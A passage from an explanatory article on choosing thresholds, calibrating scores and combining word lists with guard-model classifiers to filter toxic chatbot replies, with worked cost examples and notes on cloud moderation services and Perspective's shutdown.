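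The other figures are rough too. The list wrongly flagged only about two of 4,412 harmless utterances, so its daily total of false alarms could be anywhere from about 50 to 1,600. Neither test measured insults in chatbots' replies, so operators should replace these rates with ones measured on their own chatbot's replies.

### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false block

The best filter depends on how much worse it is to show a toxic reply than to block a harmless one. The same comparison gives the threshold that a reply's probability p of being toxic must reach before the filter blocks it.

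- Letting it through costs p × c(miss) on average.
- Blocking it costs (1 − p) × c(false block) on average.
- Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × c(false block) is less than p × c(miss).

Solving for p gives the rule:

**flag the reply if p > c(false block) / (c(false block) + c(miss))**

An operator doesn't have to put a money value on missing a toxic reply or blocking a harmless one, because the threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. The operator can ask how many harmless replies it would be worth blocking to stop one toxic reply. If the answer is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. If it is one, the threshold is 50%.

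The ratio can differ between categories. An operator might set it at 5 for mild swearing and 500 for a racial slur, which gives thresholds of 17% and 0.2%. Some services help by scoring severity separately. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes one score for how likely a reply is to be harmful and another for how serious the harm would be, and a reply can score low on one and high on the other.

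The next table gives the total cost of a day's errors, counting each false block as 1.

| Filter | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 50 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Word list | 1,754 | 8,540 | 38,700 | 76,400 |
| BiLSTM | 30,080 | 30,800 | 34,000 | 38,000 |
| Guard model, flagging 1% of harmless replies | 10,042 | 10,420 | 12,100 | 14,200 |

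If a miss is no worse than a false block, the operator is better off using none of these filters at these settings. The list becomes worthwhile when a miss is about 4 times as bad as a false block, and the BiLSTM becomes better than the list at about 43 times. Even with 10,000 false blocks a day, the guard model is a better choice than the list once a miss is about 13 times as bad.

An operator could change the BiLSTM's threshold, though. Its 3% precision is an average over everything it flags, and replies that score just above the threshold have a lower chance than that of being toxic. An operator who puts the ratio at 50 would block only replies with at least a 2% chance of being toxic, so with a higher threshold the BiLSTM's errors might do less harm than the table suggests.

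The filter's running cost also matters. Waibl and colleagues compare two imaginary filters, one that catches 95% of harmful text at a dollar a call and one that catches 90% at a tenth of a cent. If 1,000 of a million daily replies were toxic, the more expensive filter would catch 50 more of them for an extra $999,000, or about $20,000 each.

### Thresholds chosen by other rules

Developers often choose a threshold without estimating how bad a miss is compared with a false block, but every threshold implies some answer. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes choosing the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. The index gives one percentage point of recall the same weight as one point of false positives. On the example traffic, the first is 10 toxic replies and the second is 9,990 harmless ones, so this threshold is the right choice only if a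 miss is 999 times as bad as a false block.

The same study's "pessimistic" alternative is to set the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This catches every toxic reply in the test set. However, a single mislabelled reply could lower the threshold almost to zero, and a new toxic reply could still score below all the known ones.

Another approach is to limit false alarms. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) allowed a classifier to flag at most 3% of harmless text and chose a threshold of 0.42, at which the classifier flagged 2.7% of harmless text and missed 2.0% of harmful text. On a million chatbot replies a day, that false-positive rate would cause about 27,000 false blocks. Setting the limit as a number of replies is safer. At that volume, an operator who will accept 500 false blocks a day needs a false-positive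 rate of about 0.05%.

Leaving the threshold at 0.5 because it is the default is a mistake. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 had their highest F1 at thresholds of around 0.1. This shows that a score of 0.5 has no special meaning, but 0.1 isn't necessarily right for a live chatbot, since the threshold that gives the best F1 depends on the share of harmful examples in the test set.

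If a filter has preset strengths, as AWS's does, the operator can test each strength on a labelled sample, multiply the number of each type of error by the harm it does, and choose the strength with the lowest total.

### Calibration

The cost rule requires a probability, but a classifier's score may not be one. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often replies are toxic: for example, 80% of the replies it scores at 0.8 are toxic. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applied to guard models. To calculate it, the tester groups verdicts by the model's confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

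Suppose a model is 95% confident about 800 replies and correct on 90% of them. It is 70% confident about another 200 and correct on 60%. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6 percentage points.

Current guard models are often further off than that. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured 13 of them on seven public test sets and found average calibration errors from 8.75% to 25.77%. The researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest error. It compares how well a text fits the label "unsafe" with how well it fits "safe". Qwen3Guard-8B averaged 13.84%, but its error was 3.2% on one set of chatbot replies and 26.9% on one set of users' messages. A developer who corrected its scores on one of these sets would still get misleading probabilities on the other.

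If a model's scores are consistently too extreme, temperature scaling may be enough to correct them. The developer converts each score to log-odds, divides by a constant called the temperature, and converts back. A score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. With a temperature of 2, the odds become the square root of 49, or 7 to 1, and the score falls to 0.875. The correction makes the scores easier to compare with a cost threshold, but it doesn't change the order of the replies, so the precision-recall curve stays the same.

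*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that rescaling scores with a single temperature cut the calibration error of ResponseGuard, a small guard model that gives only a label, from 4.3% to 1.5%. In the same study, 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that writes out its reasoning first were practically 0 or 1. That model kept only about a tenth of its recall when the researchers limited false positives to 1%. Scores like these leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. If 3% of harmless replies score exactly 1, for example, no threshold can reduce the false-positive rate to 1% without letting everything through.

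Low calibration error doesn't make a filter useful either. In the example, one reply in 1,000 is toxic, so a program that gave every reply a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish toxic replies from the others.

### Correcting scores for the base rate

If toxic text is more common in a test set than in live traffic, as it was in Perspective's half-toxic set, scores calibrated on that set will be too high for live traffic. Hartmann and colleagues add that a Perspective score did not correspond to how common toxicity was, how severe the text was or how many labellers agreed. LLaDA-Guard's probabilities are also calculated on the assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

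An operator can correct scores calibrated on a half-toxic set for the lower share of toxic replies in live traffic, if the kinds of toxic and harmless text are the same in both. The example traffic has 999 harmless replies for each toxic one, so the odds that a live reply is toxic are the score's odds divided by 999. The score threshold is therefore much higher than the corresponding threshold on the live probability.

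| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Flag if the probability exceeds | Flag if the score exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.990 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.909 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.500 |

An operator who leaves such a filter's threshold at 0.5 is acting as if letting one toxic reply through were as bad as wrongly blocking 999 harmless ones. Few scores are calibrated well enough for the difference between 0.990 and 0.999 to mean much, so the operator should use the table to choose a starting threshold and then count the errors on labelled replies that score near it.

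A filter that checks a streamed reply sentence by sentence has many chances to make a mistake. If each check has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly flagging a harmless sentence, a harmless 20-sentence reply has about a 2% chance of being cut off. In the streaming test in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but at a threshold of 0.5 it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. An operator filtering a stream therefore needs to choose the threshold by testing on streamed text.

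### Regenerating a reply instead of refusing

A false block harms the user less if the chatbot writes another reply. Suppose we count the harm of a refusal as 1 and the harm of waiting for a second draft as 0.05. If the filter blocks the second draft too, the chatbot refuses.

If the filter blocks 3% of harmless second drafts, a false block is 0.05 + 0.03, or 0.08, times as bad as a refusal. The BiLSTM's 30,000 false blocks a day then do as much harm as 2,400 refusals instead of 30,000. The filter becomes worth using when a miss is about 3 times as bad as a refusal, instead of 33 times. For an operator who considers a miss 20 times as bad, the probability threshold falls from 4.8% to 0.4%. A service that regenerates replies should therefore flag many more of them than one that refuses.

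Most of that advantage disappears when the question sets off the filter, as with questions about being gay. If the filter blocks half of the second drafts, a false block is 0.55 times as bad as a refusal, and the BiLSTM is worth using only when a miss is at least about 18 times as bad as a refusal. The operator should measure how often the filter blocks second drafts on each subject before lowering the threshold.

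Guard models that take the user's message into account can make the problem worse. Lek and colleagues attached the same 250 safe replies first to safe messages and then to unsafe ones. With the unsafe messages, Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points and WildGuard's by 31. If a chatbot politely refused a hateful message, such a model could block the refusal as well, and would then probably block a second one. The verdicts of ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use a separate template for replies, hardly changed.

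A second draft can also be toxic. If a provocative question produces a toxic reply 40% of the time and the filter misses 8% of toxic replies, 3.2% of second drafts will be toxic and reach the user. When Google Cloud's filter blocks a reply, it clears the text and gives the model no feedback, so the operator's program has to add an instruction such as "answer without insulting anyone". After one or two attempts, sending a prewritten reply is safer.

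### Combining a list with a classifier

Combining the two methods can catch more toxic replies than either method alone or block fewer harmless ones, but it rarely does both. The table uses the daily example and assumes the filters make mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Toxic replies caught | Harmless replies blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 246 | 1,000 | 20% |
| BiLSTM alone | 920 | 30,000 | 3% |
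| Block if either flags the reply | 940 | 31,000 | 3% |
| Run the BiLSTM only on the list's hits | 226 | 30 | 88% |
| Run the guard model only on the BiLSTM's hits | 881 | 300 | 75% |

**Blocking if either method fires** gives a recall of 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the two methods' recalls. Here the combined recall is 1 − 0.754 × 0.08, or 94%. Adding the list to the BiLSTM catches 20 more toxic replies but causes about 970 more false blocks, so it is worth doing only if a miss is nearly 50 times as bad as a false block.

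The independence assumption probably overstates how much the list adds, because a classifier is likely to catch most replies that contain obvious swear words. The list could catch anywhere from none to all 80 of the replies that the BiLSTM missed. The gain can be much larger with a weaker classifier, as it was in Sood and colleagues' test.

**Running the classifier only on list hits** gives a recall of R₁ × R₂. Even a perfect classifier can't catch toxic replies that the list misses, so at least 754 a day would get through. This method is cheaper to run because the classifier checks about 1,250 replies instead of a million.

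The estimate of 30 false blocks is almost certainly too low, because harmless replies that contain swear words are hard to classify correctly. If the BiLSTM wrongly flagged half of the word list's 1,000 false hits, precision would fall from 88% to 31%.

**Running a slower model on the classifier's hits** is more useful for a chatbot because the first stage has high recall. The guard model in the last row checks only about 3% of the replies. Assuming that the two models make independent errors is again too optimistic. If the guard model wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless replies it received, as the best model did on TRACE's harder test, it would block 4,500 of them and precision would fall to 16%. That is still far fewer than the 30,000 harmless replies the BiLSTM would block alone, though the combination would miss 39 more toxic replies.

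The second stage can check only the cases the first model is unsure about, rather than everything it flags. When ResponseGuard handed off the half of the test cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 15.3% to 4.1%. The reasoning model in the same study took about 10 seconds per verdict, compared with 68 milliseconds for ResponseGuard, so the delay would be tolerable only for a small share of replies.

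Referral works only if the model's confidence means the same thing on new text. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a small guard model that decided a case alone when its confidence exceeded a threshold set on development data, and otherwise passed the case to a person or a stronger model. On unfamiliar kinds of input, a version without the paper's calibration training was accurate on the cases it decided, but it decided a much smaller share of all cases, which would have overwhelmed the reviewers on a live service.

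**Using a short list alongside the classifier** makes sense for a few words that must never appear. Suppose a chatbot produces a particular slur in 40 replies a day and the classifier catches 95% of them, so two still reach users. Adding the word to a list blocks both if the spelling matches, and causes few false blocks if the operator's rule has no exceptions for that word. The operator can then choose the classifier's threshold to suit everything else.

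### A two-stage filter for biology documents

Running a classifier only on list hits can work well when harmful text nearly always contains telltale words. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology from a language model's training data. They had another language model extract technical terms from research papers and kept 6,178 of the terms. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a small transformer classifier.

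The list alone had 98% recall on both of the researchers' test sets. Its precision was 58% on the first set, drawn from existing collections of labelled papers, and 44% on the second, which also included web documents. It wrongly flagged about 54% of the harmless documents in the first set and 69% in the second, as calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. But it flagged only 8.42% of the main training data, because most web pages have nothing to do with virology.

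The recall figure is less certain than it looks, because the web documents in the second test came from those the list had already flagged. The test therefore couldn't measure what the list missed on the web. The basic idea is still sound, since it is difficult to explain a laboratory technique without technical terms. But the same arrangement suits a toxicity filter badly, because people can easily insult somebody without swearing.

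Adding the classifier as a second stage spared many harmless documents. In the data for the final phase of training, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%. The researchers set the classifier's threshold at only 0.0105 because they preferred removing too many documents to missing toxic ones. If the classifier's scores were calibrated, that threshold would mean treating a missed toxic document as about 94 times as bad as a harmless one wrongly removed. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages removed 2.02% of documents.

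Keeping those documents seems to have done little harm. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models on the differently filtered data and tested them on the kind of biology the filters were meant to exclude. The average score was 39.7% without filtering, 29.9% with the list alone and 30.4% when the classifier also reviewed the data for the final phase. On general knowledge, the model filtered with both methods scored 57.9%, compared with 55.5% for the list alone. Both differences between the two filtered models are small enough that they could be due to chance.

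### How cloud services pair the two methods

The large cloud companies sell word lists and classifiers together. AWS offers both in a single "guardrail", which also covers forbidden topics and sensitive information. A company using the guardrail can set the word filter separately for users' messages and the chatbot's replies, blocking words in one and only reporting them in the other. This is useful for a service that tolerates swearing from users but not from its chatbot.

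Microsoft includes classifiers and blocklists in the default settings for its Azure OpenAI models, and customers can choose different thresholds for messages and replies. The classifiers are neural networks that cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers can also create their own blocklists of terms or regular expressions, a feature still in preview.

An example from Microsoft Tech Community shows why a customer might need a custom pattern. The classifier rated a Chinese message about self-harm as "safe", but a custom pattern blocked it. The pattern matched any of three characters that can be used to write "cut", followed by the character for "hand".

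Customers should check whether the filter is on. Google Cloud's adjustable filters for Gemini are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward. A customer who moved from an older model and relied on the defaults could have lost the filter without noticing.

### Re-testing when something changes

Word lists and classifiers can both become less accurate as language changes. Ansari and colleagues cite a study of Twitch that found 196,448 toxic messages in which people had replaced letters with emotes, a trick that earlier methods missed. Chatbots could learn such tricks from newer training data.

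The supplier can also change the filter. AWS updates its profanity list, so a reply that passed last month might not pass today. Google Cloud doesn't update the adjustable filter for a model version it has already released, but it may change the filter for the next one. According to Hartmann and colleagues, developers who call OpenAI's moderation service by the name "omni-moderation-latest" may get a different model without changing anything.

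A change to the chatbot can change the best threshold even if the filter stays the same. Suppose a better model produces 100 toxic replies a day instead of 1,000. The BiLSTM would catch 92 of them and still block 30,000 harmless replies, so its precision would fall from 3% to 0.3%. The filter would be worth using only if a miss were at least about 326 times as bad as a false block. After such an improvement, the operator should usually raise the threshold.

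Two test sets help the operator find out whether the filter, the chatbot or its users have changed. The first set stays fixed, so any difference in its results must come from the filter. The operator runs the old and new versions of the filter on this set and reads only the replies they classify differently, which takes much less time than labelling everything again. The second set is a fresh sample of live replies, drawn from each score band every month or after each change of chatbot. If results on the fixed set are steady but recall on the fresh sample falls, the chatbot or its users have changed.

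The operator should run a new filter for a few days before letting it block anything, and should record the versions of the chatbot, filter, word list and guard model's instructions with each result. Otherwise, if the number of flagged replies suddenly drops, nobody will be able to tell whether the chatbot became politer or the filter more lenient.

### Perspective's retraining and closure

Researchers who relied on Perspective had this problem. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an old version. It announced updates only in an online group, and said it could not announce all of them there.

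Hartmann and colleagues report that other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts, with a later version of the classifier. Although the texts were the same, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number scored as toxic. An operator with a fixed threshold could have seen flags fall by half and concluded that the chatbot had improved. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a published toxicity ranking, so a model's position depended partly on when it was tested.

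Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the company won't help customers move to another service, though it notes that similar tools exist.

None of the obvious alternatives to Perspective is a direct substitute. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so its scores reflect much the same definition of toxicity as Perspective's. But it covers seven languages to Perspective's 18, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free but has fixed categories. Guard models such as Llama Guard let operators write their own policy, but operators then have to track changes to both the policy's wording and the model.

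An operator moving from Perspective to another classifier can't look up the equivalent of a 0.8 threshold. While Perspective is still running, the operator can score a labelled set of replies with both systems and save the results. The new threshold should be the one with the lowest weighted error on the human labels, because matching Perspective's decisions would preserve its mistakes. The operator can still use the saved scores to see which replies the new filter will treat differently.

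An operator who misses the deadline can still label replies and choose a threshold for the new filter, but can't compare it with Perspective on those replies. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, so the operator can still compare the two filters on social media posts and similar material. The researchers recommend these scores only for historical comparison and prefer human labels for new tests.
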